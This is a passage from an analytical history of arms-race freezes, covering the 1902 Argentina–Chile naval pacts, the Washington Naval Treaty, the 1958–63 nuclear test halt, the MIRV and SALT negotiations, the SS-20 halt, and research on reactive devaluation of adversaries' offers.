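Both prefer a joint halt to a joint race. But A does better by racing whether B halts (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1), and the same is true of B. If they decide separately and only once, both will race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had halted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

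A halt can last if each side can see what the other is doing and can start again. Suppose the payoffs are yearly, and A cheats for one year before B notices and resumes the race. A gains one point that year and loses one in every later year, so cheating leaves it worse off if the halt would otherwise have lasted more than two years. If A can hide its cheating for five years, it gains five points, which take another five years of racing to wipe out. Schelling thought arms agreements, written or not, were enforced mainly by the expectation that each side would hold back only as long as the other did.

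We could swap A and B in the table without changing anything. Jervis notes that the early theorists generally treated the two rivals as interchangeable, which is why they say so little about rank. But real rivals are often unequal. Suppose a leader spends £12 million a year on a race and values the ground it gains at £10 million. It should accept a halt, even though it would give up a growing lead. If it values the ground at £15 million, it should refuse. So rank stops mattering only when the race costs even the likely winner more than winning is worth.

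The argument also supports restraint in general rather than freezes in particular. Schelling thought the question of whether enemies should agree to have more weapons, fewer, or different ones was still open. Many experts in 1960 expected the next generation of missiles to be easier to hide and protect. If they were right, a freeze that year would have left both sides relying on vulnerable missiles, which their owners would be tempted to fire first.

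### Argentina and Chile, 1902

Argentina and Chile had disputed their border since the mid-nineteenth century, and by the 1890s both were buying warships from European yards. Bóveda writes in *Las maniobras navales de 1902* that they were also competing for prestige and dominance in South America, and that the rivalry threatened Argentina's ambitious plans for economic progress. By early 1902 Argentina had two armoured cruisers on order in Italy, and Chile two battleships in Britain.

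Britain, which had extensive trade and investments in Chile and Argentina, persuaded them to negotiate, according to the encyclopedia article *May Pacts (1902)*. Chile's foreign minister, José Francisco Vergara Donoso, and the Argentine envoy, José Antonio Terry, met in Santiago to agree on rules for settling disputes of any kind, according to their preliminary act, reprinted in the Chilean pamphlet *La Paz Chileno-Arjentina*. On 28 May 1902 they signed agreements on settling disputes, the border and the two navies.

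The naval agreement appeared in English as the *Convention between Chile and the Argentine Republic* (1907). Both governments gave up the ships they had on order and promised to reduce their fleets to a reasonable balance within a year. For five years, neither would add to its navy without giving the other 18 months' notice. Coastal defences were exempt.

Chile and Argentina settled the details in January 1903. Chile disarmed a battleship and Argentina disarmed two cruisers. Britain bought the unfinished Chilean battleships that December, partly to keep Russia from getting them, and renamed them *Swiftsure* and *Triumph*. Japan bought the Argentine cruisers and used them against Russia a few months later. The two governments were lucky that other countries were preparing for war, because the sales recovered much of what they had spent.

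Rank mattered little here mainly because the fleets were close to equal. Argentina had a larger population and a faster-growing economy, so it could probably have won a long arms race, but it would have had to pay for one. Chile had unsettled disputes with Peru and Bolivia and did not want Argentina to intervene in them. In the preliminary act, Argentina promised to stay out of Chile's affairs on the Pacific coast, which may have been worth more to Chile than two battleships, and Chile disclaimed any wish to expand.

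The case shows that rivals can stop when both find a race too expensive. It is weaker evidence that the proposer's rank is irrelevant, because neither country was clearly ahead and an outsider brought them together. The pact also did not restrain other countries. After Brazil ordered dreadnought battleships, Argentina ordered two in 1910, and Chile soon followed.

### The Washington Conference, 1921–22

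The United States began a programme of 16 capital ships in 1916, and by late 1921 it had finished one. Japan had planned a fleet of eight new battleships and eight new battle cruisers, and Britain was about to start building again to keep up. On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three countries stop building capital ships for at least ten years. He named the ships each country would give up. The table gives the figures from Harding and Hughes (1921), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, and the number of ships each country would have kept, as reported in The Spectator (1921).

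| | New ships given up | Older ships scrapped | Total tonnage given up | Ships kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 (618,000 tons) | 15 (227,740 tons) | 845,740 | 18 |
| Britain | 4 (172,000 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 583,375 | 22 |
| Japan | 7 (289,100 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) | 448,928 | 10 |

This went further than a freeze, because it cut existing fleets as well as stopping new construction. The United States offered to give up the most. It had already spent more than $330 million on its 15 new ships, while Britain had not yet laid down its four.

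The treaty of February 1922 eventually allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy received 175,000 tons each. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship it had hurried to finish, so the United States completed two more ships and Britain built two new ones.

#### What Congress would have paid for

Hughes was offering to scrap ships that his government might never have finished. Thomas Buckley, writing in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), finds that President Warren Harding's administration seriously doubted that Congress would pay to complete them, let alone to maintain them and build the smaller ships needed to support them. Voters wanted lower taxes, and Senator William Borah had already proposed that the three countries halve their naval building. Congress would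 not even pay for all the ships the treaty eventually allowed.

However, the treaty saved less than its supporters hoped. American naval spending stayed at about $350 million a year through the 1920s, as money moved to aircraft carriers and naval aviation.

The treaty did give the United States a better position than a race might have. Buckley reports that if the United States, Britain and Japan had all completed their programmes, their tonnages in 1928 would have been in a ratio of about 10:11:9. The treaty gave the Americans equality with Britain and a large margin over Japan. But total tonnage understates what the Americans gave up, because much of Britain's was in older ships. The British Admiralty expected the United States to have 24 modern capital ships by 1928 and Britain to have 13.

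Harding, too, wanted more than to save money. A month before the conference, he told his Senate ally Henry Cabot Lodge that he felt strongly about completing the six battle cruisers. Lodge did not expect Britain or Japan to accept the American offer, and thought a refusal would put the blame on them. Harding expected Congress to support his naval plans if they refused. He told a journalist that he would start by talking "sweetly and patiently" to the other powers, but that if they refused, the United States would race. Because a refusal would also have been useful to him, the offer is poor evidence of how badly he wanted to stop.

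#### Why Britain and Japan accepted

Britain still had the most capital ships, but it was deep in debt to the United States. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, feared that a naval race would hold back the economy, and even the Admiralty's projections showed that the Americans could outbuild Britain. But he was not ready to give in without a treaty. He told friends he would "pawn his shirt" before letting the United States dominate the seas, and by early 1921 his government had reluctantly decided to build.

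Britain had already sought a naval agreement at the Paris peace conference in 1919. Lloyd George wanted limits that would keep Britain's navy dominant, and he threatened to withhold support for the League of Nations unless President Wilson agreed. Wilson refused. The race was expensive for Britain and the United States then too, but they could not reach an agreement until Britain accepted equal battle fleets.

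Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had admitted in 1919 that his country was "simply not up to" competing with the United States. Japan was soon in a recession, and he wanted a way out of his own building programme. But his navy had long held that it needed at least 70 per cent of American strength to defend Japan, and Hughes offered 60. In messages quoted in *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow 2022), naval officials in Tokyo called 70 per cent "absolutely mandatory", then agreed to give it up because a failed conference would bring a race that Japan could not win.

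In return, Katō got a promise from the United States and Britain not to build further fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, including Guam and the Philippines. Without strong bases there, the American fleet would have found it hard to fight near Japan, so Japan became the strongest naval power in its region despite having fewer ships.

His chief naval adviser, Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, who was no relation, argued that the bargain was a bad one because the United States could use its enormous industry to build ships quickly once a war began, so Japan needed a large navy in peacetime. He saw the offer as an attempt to freeze Japan into inferiority and take away its supremacy in East Asia. The navy minister overruled him but died in 1923. Katō Kanji's supporters gained influence in the navy, and Japan left the treaty system in the 1930s.

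#### How far rank mattered

All three countries wanted to save money, as the shared-interest view predicts, but the terms depended largely on America's wealth. Britain gave up its traditional first place and Japan accepted a lower ratio because both expected to do worse in an arms race. This is much how states that are falling behind should behave. The United States, by contrast, was ahead in money and shipbuilding when it made the offer, but Congress did not want to use that lead.

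Costlow argues that the treaty mostly confirmed cuts that governments had already decided to make for financial reasons. Evidence that Japan and the American Congress wanted to spend less supports him. But John H. Maurer, in the collection he edited with Goldstein, shows that none of the three navies expected to stop building completely. American admirals wanted to finish the 1916 programme, British ministers expected to build at least eight new ships, and Japanese planners considered keeping a smaller programme. An agreement to build somewhat fewer ships would also have saved money. So Hughes's offer probably changed what the three countries built, even if all three would have had to economise without it.

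### The nuclear test halt, 1958–63

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests was reaching people far from the test sites, including people in the countries doing the testing. The Soviet Union had been calling for a ban for several years when it announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing. In a message reported in *End of Nuclear Tests*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his government could not let people's health be "harmed irreparably". He also reserved the right to resume testing if other countries did not stop.

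The timing was very convenient for the Soviet Union, as the calendar for 1958 shows.

| Date in 1958 | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | Carries out an intensive series | Prepares its next series |
| 31 March | Announces a halt | Still preparing |
| April to August | Does not test | Carries out 35 tests in the Pacific (Hardtack I) |
| 22 August | Still not testing | Offers to suspend tests for a year once talks begin |
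| September and October | Resumes in late September | Carries out a second series in Nevada (Hardtack II) |
| 31 October | Still testing | Stops |
| 3 November | Carries out its last test of the year | Not testing |

In his 1958 *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, President Eisenhower called it "peculiar" that Moscow announced a halt to nuclear tests just after a Soviet series of "unprecedented intensity" and just before an American one. According to The Press's *World Reactions To Soviet A-Bomb Move* (1958), American officials conceded that the announcement was shrewd propaganda, and some Democrats in Congress blamed the administration for letting Moscow move first.

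But the Americans also planned to stop when they had finished the tests they most wanted. In a report published by the U.S. State Department, a working group advised against stopping before the Hardtack tests were over. It expected the United States to have tested warhead designs in every weight class from 100 to 20,000 pounds by the end of 1958. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, told him that April that a halt after Hardtack would preserve for a few years a technical advantage that the United States would otherwise lose.

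The United States had more testing experience, with nearly 200 tests by the end of 1958 to the Soviet Union's 80 or so. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles used this lead to explain why Moscow seemed to be losing interest in a halt that autumn. Time's *Nuclear Tests Stop* reports that he described a theory, held by some Western experts, that Soviet scientists had learned at talks in Geneva that summer how far behind they were. The magazine also reported that the Soviet side wanted to keep testing until it had roughly matched the American and British total for the year, which was close to demanding a catch-up clause.

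Eisenhower said in November that the latest Soviet tests had freed the United States from its promise to suspend testing, but he kept the suspension in place. None of the three nuclear powers then tested for almost three years, even without a treaty or inspectors. Schelling called this a genuine case of arms control. He thought each side was probably holding back because it expected the other to resume testing if it tested first.

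A halt that rests on this expectation lasts only as long as each side wants it to. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of more than fifty tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. It had evidently prepared for them while the halt was still in force, and the United States soon resumed testing too.

#### Why the 1963 treaty was partial

In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow in July and agreed on a treaty in less than two weeks. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The negotiators had given up on a complete ban because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets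 would accept at most three.

The partial ban stopped most of the fallout, which harmed everyone, and left both superpowers free to keep improving their weapons. Both carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. This suggests the shared danger was a real motive, but that neither government wanted to stop competing.

The treaty was also easier to accept because the two sides led in different areas, and each could see an advantage for itself. McNamara told the Senate that the treaty would help the United States prolong its technical lead, because underground testing was harder and the Americans had more experience of it. American military chiefs worried that the Soviet Union would keep its lead in very large bombs, which it had just tested.

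France and China refused to sign. Both were far behind and still needed atmospheric tests; China did not explode its first bomb until October 1964. Rank mattered a great deal to them because signing would have meant stopping before they caught up.

### Why these halts succeeded when other offers failed

The proposers in these cases differed widely in rank. Britain, an outsider, brought Argentina and Chile together. The United States made its offer in 1921, when it had a financial lead, and the Soviet Union was first to stop testing in 1958, although it had much less testing experience. This fits the third view, that an offer is weak evidence of who is ahead.

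The recipients' motives are more revealing than the proposers'. Japan and Britain agreed to a naval freeze in 1922 because they expected a race to cost them more and leave them worse off. Countries that refused a freeze usually thought they could gain by continuing to arm. Germany was enlarging its army in 1899, and the Soviet Union was about to expand its missile force quickly when it turned down Johnson's offer in 1964.

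The agreed halts also gave the side with weaker forces something more than a halt. Argentina and Chile settled on rough equality, and Japan got a promise about Pacific bases to make up for its lower ratio. Johnson's freeze and Churchill's naval holiday offered only a halt.

Schelling suggested one reason why such additions help. Any single limit is likely to favour one side, but if negotiators combine several, the advantages may partly cancel out. The agreements of 1902 and 1922 both did this by combining limits on ships with promises about territory or bases. The test ban's negotiators instead dropped the part they could not agree on.

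All three halts were fairly easy to check from outside. A government could not easily hide a battleship under construction, and instruments in other countries could detect most atmospheric tests. Johnson's freeze, by contrast, would have sent inspectors into Soviet factories. But Germany refused Churchill's naval holiday even though Britain could have counted new German battleships just as easily, so being easy to check was not enough to secure a freeze.

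By these standards, Kuropatkin's first plan of 1898, a bargain between two fairly equal rivals, had better prospects than the proposal Russia took to The Hague. But like the pact between Argentina and Chile, it did not bind other powers.

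## Whether the terms of an offer show whom it favours

The three views rely on different evidence. Analysts who think a proposer is falling behind look for a weak economy or a rival's new weapon. Those who think it is guarding a lead look for signs that the lead is shrinking, and those who think it wants relief from cost or danger look at budgets and private letters. Much of this evidence stays secret for decades, but the terms of an offer usually become public quickly. Every freeze bans some activities and allows others. A government can change which ones it bans without any change in its place in the race, as Muraviev did in 1898 when he chose to cap troops rather than guns. The terms may therefore be a better guide to whom an offer favours than the proposer's place in the race.

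### The offers on MIRVs, 1970

To acquire MIRVs, which let one missile strike several targets, a country has to test them in flight, produce them, and deploy them on missiles in silos or submarines. A freeze can stop any of these activities and allow the others.

The United States began flight tests in August 1968. By June 1969 it had carried out seven with its land-based Minuteman missile and planned 21 more over the next year, according to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), which draws on the Nixon administration's records. The Soviet Union had tested only a simpler system, which released several warheads without aiming them separately.

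American officials disagreed about who would gain from a MIRV moratorium. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* record that President Nixon raised the question in June 1969. General Earle Wheeler, the senior military officer, did not think the United States would benefit. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, thought a ban might leave the two sides about even, but added that if the Soviet tests had all succeeded, the Soviets had moved ahead. Kissinger wanted officials to agree on who would gain from a ban on deployment and, separately, who would gain from a ban on testing.

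At the strategic arms talks in Vienna in April 1970, the Americans and the Soviets both proposed to ban deployment. The Americans also proposed to ban testing, but not production, and demanded on-site inspection. The Soviets proposed to ban production but not testing, and refused inspection.

| Activity | Where the United States stood | Where the Soviet Union stood | American offer | Soviet offer |
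|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight testing | Nearly finished | Not started | Ban | Allow |
| Production | Had a design to produce | Had no tested design | Allow | Ban |
| Deployment | Close | Years away | Ban | Ban |

A ban on testing would have had little effect on the United States, which finished its tests that summer, but would have prevented the Soviet Union from developing a MIRV. A ban on production would have stopped American factories just when they had a working design to produce and the Soviet Union did not. Both offers would have kept MIRVs off American missiles, so even the American one required the United States to give something up. But under the American offer, the United States could have stored thousands of MIRVs and fitted them quickly if the agreement collapsed, while the Soviet Union would have had to begin testing.

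An American delegate, evidently Raymond Garthoff, told the broadcaster WGBH that this made the proposal "on the face of it unacceptable to the Soviets". The delegation asked Washington to let it add a ban on production, but Washington refused.

The Soviet offer was just as convenient for the side that made it. Under its ban on production, the Soviet Union could have gone on testing until its design was as good as the American one, while the United States could not have produced any MIRVs. This would have worked much like a catch-up clause. The National Security Archive's *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* records that Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet delegate, argued for the ban at a session on 27 April. Neither side could have checked the ban from outside. American officials could watch for flight tests with radar and satellites, but they could not see into a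 factory or count the warheads on a missile in its silo.

The demand for inspection made agreement even less likely. A State Department memorandum of March 1970, published by the National Security Archive, warned that a ban on deployment alone would require very intrusive inspection and that the Soviets would almost certainly refuse it. The memorandum recommended relying on a ban on flight tests. A month later, the White House asked for both the test ban and the inspections.

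Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger wanted the Soviets to refuse the American offer. The Senate had voted 72 to 6 to urge a halt to deploying new strategic weapons, and the White House needed an offer that would satisfy Congress without stopping the American programme. Nixon had told Kissinger in October 1969 that MIRVs were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on".

The Americans had honest reasons to worry about cheating. At the meeting in June 1969, Wheeler warned that the Soviets might disguise their tests by using shorter-range missiles, and Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, said that clouds continuously covered more than half of the areas his agency had to search. Nixon also said that the Americans should raise inspection and get something in return if they gave it up, which sounds more like haggling than sabotage. But none of this explains why Washington refused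 to let its delegates offer a ban on production, which would have left the Americans no worse off if the Soviets had turned it down. Kieninger's explanation is more convincing. The terms of the American offer show who would have gained if Moscow had accepted, but they are a poor guide to whether Nixon wanted Moscow to accept.

A ban on all three activities would have been fairer, but it would still have left the United States with a tested design and the Soviet Union without one. Senior Soviet officials told the delegate interviewed by WGBH that they thought their government would have accepted this disadvantage. Garthoff was more cautious in an interview in the National Security Archive. He thought Moscow had not yet decided, and said "we'll never know" because the Americans never made the offer.

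The date mattered as much as the choice of activity. A test ban in July 1968 would have stopped both countries before their first MIRV flight, but by the summer of 1970 a ban with the same wording would have locked in an American lead. Garthoff blamed the lost time on the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, which delayed the talks, and on the change of administration in Washington. Before the talks began, Time's *A Season for Reason* predicted that the Soviets would put off serious bargaining until they had caught up.

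### How the American lead disappeared

The United States had good reason to want a MIRV ban. Its lead was unlikely to last, because Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads. In June 1969 the American arms control agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union would be able to fit eight warheads to each of its largest missiles, the SS-9s. With 400 of these it could aim 3,200 accurate warheads at American missile silos. The United States expected to have only about 2,100 warheads on its whole Minuteman force.

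Gerard Smith, who ran the agency and led the American delegation, proposed a general freeze he called "Stop Where We Are". It would have covered land-based missile launchers, missile defences and MIRVs. He warned that leaving some weapons out would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon called the plan a gimmick and forbade him to present it.

Nixon and Kissinger expected the United States to stay ahead. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the American lead in warheads would last for the five years of the SALT I agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974. It replaced many older land-based missiles with new ones that carried MIRVs, and by Kieninger's account it was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to this force.

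In the spring of 1973, Kissinger described a total freeze on MIRVs in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. The Soviets could neither test nor deploy any. The United States would stop at 350 Minuteman missiles with MIRVs instead of the planned 550, and at 416 Poseidon submarine missiles with MIRVs instead of 496. He called this "one-sided" and expected an equally one-sided reply, such as a demand that the Americans dismantle their MIRVs.

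Nixon approved a narrower freeze that covered only land-based missiles. The United States would keep its 350 missiles with MIRVs and the Soviet Union would have none. In return, the Soviets could keep their larger total of missiles, and both countries could put MIRVs on submarines. Brezhnev flatly rejected the idea in May. In August Kissinger privately described the American position as "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

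In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed on an equal limit of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs, well above what either country had. More than two years later, according to Scoville (1977) in *The Politics of Achieving Meaningful Arms Control*, the United States still had only about 1,000, and the Soviet Union was just starting to build up towards the limit.

MIRVs were dangerous even if both sides had equal numbers. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying each one. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker needs 2,000 missiles, twice as many as it has. If each carries eight, it can attack every silo with 250 missiles and keep 750 in reserve. Both sides then have a reason to fire first in a crisis. Kissinger saw this by March 1973, when he told a colleague that even equal numbers of MIRVs would create "a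 first strike world again".

On 3 December 1974, Kissinger told reporters he regretted not having considered "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully during his first two years in office (Arms Control Wonk, *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of*, 2009). A 2016 Arms Control Wonk article says this regret lacked candour. The criticism is fair, because one of his aides had sent him the forecast of 3,200 Soviet warheads in June 1969.

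### The 1972 freeze on launchers

The SALT I Interim Agreement left MIRVs out and froze launchers instead. The table adds together each side's launchers on land and in submarines.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Frozen in 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers | 1,710 | About 2,358 | Yes |
| Missile warheads | About 5,900 | About 3,700 | No |
| Heavy bombers | About 450 | About 190 | No |

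The Soviet Union led by 38 per cent in launchers, and the United States led by 59 per cent in warheads. The warhead figures come from a letter that Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, wrote in June 1972 to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California.

American officials thought they had gained because the freeze bound only the Soviets in practice. Soviet shipyards were building eight or nine missile submarines a year, while the United States had no programme that the agreement would stop. The officials' Special SALT Briefing Notes said the United States was "stopping at least part of their programs while we continue our own". The next American missile submarine could not be ready before 1978, a year after the freeze was due to expire.

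According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their February 1972 meeting, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Kissinger it would be hard to persuade Moscow that the freeze was more than a device for stopping a Soviet programme while the Americans prepared a new one. He thought the American submarine programme was "neatly timed" to begin when the freeze ended. Dobrynin had a point, since, according to the briefing notes, the new submarine was expected to strengthen the American position in the next round of talks.

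Moscow also had reasons to be satisfied. In December 1970 it had formally proposed an agreement on missile defences alone, which would have left it free to modernise its missiles, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. A freeze on launchers was among the concessions Moscow made to get the treaty on missile defences, and it was a small one. Scoville thought the Soviet land-based force had apparently reached its intended size about a year before the signing. The Soviets could still improve the missiles in their silos and develop MIRVs for them.

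According to the American briefing notes, critics were likely to object that the Soviets could catch up in MIRVs but the Americans could not catch up in missiles. This was the most serious objection to the agreement. The agreement protected the Soviet lead in launchers by freezing them for five years, but it did not limit warheads, so the United States had to keep competing to hold its lead in them.

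An American official replied that the United States could not have closed the gap in launchers within five years anyway, and that a permanent agreement would need different numbers (remarks reproduced by the European history archive CVCE, 2003). His argument was sound, but it depended on the freeze being short, and the Soviets used those five years to develop and deploy MIRVs. A Defense Department history instead defends the higher Soviet ceiling as compensation for better American technology.

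The official defence was that the Soviets had an active missile programme and the United States did not. In May 1972 Marshall Wright, who handled relations with Congress, predicted that this argument would persuade only the most sophisticated 5 per cent of Americans, and that the rest would ask why the United States had no such programme.

### Brezhnev's halt on SS-20s, 1982

The SS-20 was a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads and a range of about 4,800 kilometres, enough to reach Western Europe but not the United States. Brezhnev announced in March 1982 that the Soviet Union would stop deploying these missiles west of the Ural mountains. By then it had deployed 300, according to NZPA-Reuter's *West sees Soviet missile freeze as propaganda ploy*, and NATO had nothing similar. NATO planned to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe, starting in late 1983. The halt would last only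 as long as the United States made no practical preparations to deploy them.

American officials objected that the halt did not cover SS-20s east of the Urals. Those just east of the mountains could still hit Western Europe, and the Soviets could easily move others within range. Edwin Meese, a White House counsellor, compared the offer to a football team wanting to freeze the score when it is 50 points ahead two-thirds of the way through a game.

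Meese was right on a simple count of these missiles, since the halt would have preserved a Soviet lead of 300 to none, or 900 warheads to none. But the Soviet Union was about to lose most of its lead in medium-range missiles, and a freeze is most useful to the side that is ahead when its lead is about to shrink. An analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London thought the announcement was partly propaganda, but also saw a real fear in it that the arms talks in Geneva might fail.

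The two governments did not agree on what to count. In the SALT talks, the Soviets had wanted to include American aircraft in Europe that could drop nuclear bombs on Soviet territory, but not Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. The Americans said their aircraft were there to protect allies and should not count as strategic weapons. *Elusive Equality* (Vigil, 2014) argues that everyone involved claimed to want equal limits, and that their conflicting definitions of equality kept the arms race in Europe going. Brezhnev could present NATO's new missiles as an attempt to gain an advantage if American aircraft counted, but the missiles were an attempt to catch up if only medium-range missiles counted.

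### The American freeze campaign

American campaigners asked for a much broader freeze that would bind both superpowers and cover testing, production and deployment. In 1970, the Americans and Soviets had each tried to restrict only some of these activities, choosing them to their own advantage.

The campaign was popular. In August 1982 the House of Representatives voted by just 204 to 202 to replace a freeze resolution with one that Reagan's administration preferred. In November voters in California, Michigan, New Jersey and at least five other states approved freeze proposals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982).

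The freeze would have stopped the same activities on both sides, so its supporters and opponents argued about the balance it would preserve. Reagan said the Soviet Union was ahead, while supporters pointed to American warheads and bombers and saw rough equality. The Heritage Foundation backed Reagan, counting at least 19 new or significantly upgraded Soviet strategic missiles since 1971 and three American ones.

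The Heritage count exaggerates the difference. It lists several versions of the same Soviet missile separately, including at least three of the SS-18. It leaves out the American Poseidon and original Minuteman III, the missiles that gave the United States its early lead in MIRVs. The count also measures how often each country introduced a missile, and a country that introduces fewer new models can still have more warheads.

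But the figures support a narrower objection to the freeze. The Soviet Union had just finished a round of modernisation, and the United States was about to begin its own. An immediate freeze would have stopped the Americans at a worse moment than the Soviets, even if their forces were equal when it began.

The date of the freeze was therefore critical, and the proposals differed on it. California's measure called for an immediate halt. The resolution that Senators Kennedy and Hatfield introduced in Congress let the superpowers decide "when and how" to freeze. If the superpowers had taken several years to agree, the United States might have deployed many of the weapons that the campaign hoped to stop.

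### Four questions to ask of an offer

A reader can work out whom a freeze would favour without first settling who is ahead. Four questions are usually enough:

1. **What is frozen?** The freeze costs most to a side that is about to do the thing it forbids. It costs little to a side that has already done it or cannot do it yet.
2. **What is left free?** Both sides will put more effort there, so the terms favour whoever can make better use of it. Churchill's naval holiday, for example, left out the battleships that Canada and the Malay States were expected to pay for.
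3. **From what date?** A few months can decide whether a new weapon falls inside or outside the freeze, and the end date matters if one side's next weapon will be ready just after it.
4. **Who has just finished a programme?** That side can afford to pause, as the Soviet Union could in March 1958 after its intensive series of nuclear tests.

If all the answers favour the same side, its rival has good reason to refuse or to ask for something in return. Both sides may accept if the answers are mixed, as they were in 1972. American officials who saw arms control as a way to compete asked much the same questions in private. Their answers were only as reliable as their forecasts. Nixon and Kissinger, for example, kept MIRVs out of the freeze because they expected the American lead to last.

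## Whether leaders were right to distrust the offers

The terms of a freeze show which side would gain if both kept to it, but a leader also has to judge whether the other side means to keep to it. Many leaders doubted that, and some judged their rivals' motives correctly. The Kaiser thought in 1898 that Russia wanted to save money, and it did. That does not prove Germany was right to oppose the halt, because a government can understand its rival's motive and still turn down a bargain that would have helped it. It can also misread the motive and lose nothing by refusing.

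### The same proposal from different authors

The American congressman Floyd Spence argued about the SALT negotiations that the Russians would accept only a treaty that was in their interest, and that such a treaty "cannot be in our best interest". Malhotra and Ginges (2010) quote him in *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* when discussing the fixed-pie bias, the belief that whatever one side gains, the other must lose.

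Reactive devaluation is a related tendency to think less of an offer because an adversary made it. In the 1980s, the psychologists Stillinger, Epelbaum, Keltner and Ross tested it by asking American pedestrians about a plan for both superpowers to halve their long-range nuclear weapons immediately and give up the rest over about fifteen years. They told some pedestrians that the plan was Gorbachev's, which it essentially was, and told others that it came from President Reagan or from a group of unnamed strategy analysts.

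When the plan was attributed to Reagan, 90 per cent thought that it favoured the United States or treated both sides equally. The figure was 80 per cent when the plan was attributed to analysts and 44 per cent when it was attributed to Gorbachev. Compared with the analysts' version, Gorbachev's name lowered the figure by 36 percentage points, while Reagan's raised it by only 10.

The result is famous, but the evidence behind it is fairly weak. Ross listed the paper as under review at the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, and later writers cite it as an unpublished manuscript. The participants were also people stopped in the street, who have less reason than officials to study a plan carefully.

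*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found the effect again with real peace plans. Israeli Jews rated a plan written by Israelis lower when they thought it came from the Palestinians. Both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when told it came from the other side. Arabs and hawkish Jews thought a proposal from a dovish Israeli government would be bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but dovish Jews did not.

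Other experiments have found little or no effect. Malhotra and Ginges surveyed 450 Israelis by telephone in 2006 about the Geneva Accords, an unofficial plan for a two-state solution. When respondents heard that most Palestinians supported the plan, 48 per cent said they would vote for it. When they heard that most Palestinians opposed it, 52 per cent did, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The opinions of other Israelis mattered much more. 57 per cent would vote for the plan if most Israelis supported it, and 39 per cent if most opposed it.

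This was a weak test of reactive devaluation because it varied who supported the plan, not who wrote it. Many respondents also seem to have doubted the polls. When asked on a seven-point scale whether most Palestinians supported the plan, respondents who had been told that most did averaged 3.5, and those who had been told the opposite averaged 3.0.

In 2022 Joshua Kertzer and colleagues published experiments in which people judged the same foreign-policy proposal under different authors' names. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed these data, which cover 760 people who decided alone and several hundred groups, in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. They report no significant effect of authorship among people deciding alone, or in groups where a leader chose after hearing from advisers. There may still be an effect too small for the experiments to detect. But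 the original 36-point penalty is probably a poor guide to how much the bias distorts decisions in general, and we cannot assume that the bias explains every refusal of a freeze.

### What an author's name reveals

It can be reasonable to think less of a proposal because an adversary wrote it. Malhotra and Ginges note that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, the other side's support for it is useful information. An adversary has presumably chosen terms that suit its own interests, including some that a short summary leaves out.

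In 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed to halve strategic forces, but they disagreed about what was strategic. The Soviet government counted any nuclear system that could reach the other side's territory. By the Heritage Foundation's figures, the United States had 3,364 systems under that definition and the Soviet Union had 2,504. The American total included 1,149 shorter-range aircraft and missiles, most of them in Europe or on aircraft carriers, while the Soviet total left out about 2,000 aircraft and missiles that could strike Western Europe but not the United States.

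Gorbachev's 50 per cent cut would have allowed the United States about 1,680 systems and the Soviet Union about 1,250. But if the United States had kept all its shorter-range systems to protect its allies, it would have had only 531 long-range missiles and bombers. A pedestrian who heard of "a 50 per cent cut" could therefore reasonably expect less from Gorbachev's version than from Reagan's, although few can have known these details.

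An official who has the full text of an offer has less excuse for judging it by who made it. The Heritage Foundation distrusted Moscow, but anyone could check its objection to the counting rule without knowing what Gorbachev wanted. The White House also liked parts of the same package, including an equal ceiling on warheads and, for the first time, Soviet acceptance that some American medium-range missiles could stay in Europe.

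### From an offer to a costly step

Leaders can use an offer as evidence about a rival if they have some idea how often different kinds of rival would make one. A sincere rival would keep to the freeze once it was accepted, while an opportunist would cheat or break out as soon as it benefited from doing so. Suppose that, out of 100 rivals of each kind, 60 sincere ones and 90 opportunists would propose a freeze. The opportunists would do so more often because they lose nothing by making a promise they do not intend to keep, while some sincere states hesitate to commit themselves.

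Some proposers also make a sacrifice, such as stopping their own programme before their rivals do. Suppose half of the sincere proposers do this, but only one in ten opportunists do.

| | Sincere rivals | Opportunists | Chance that the rival is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any offer | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Propose a freeze | 60 | 90 | 40% |
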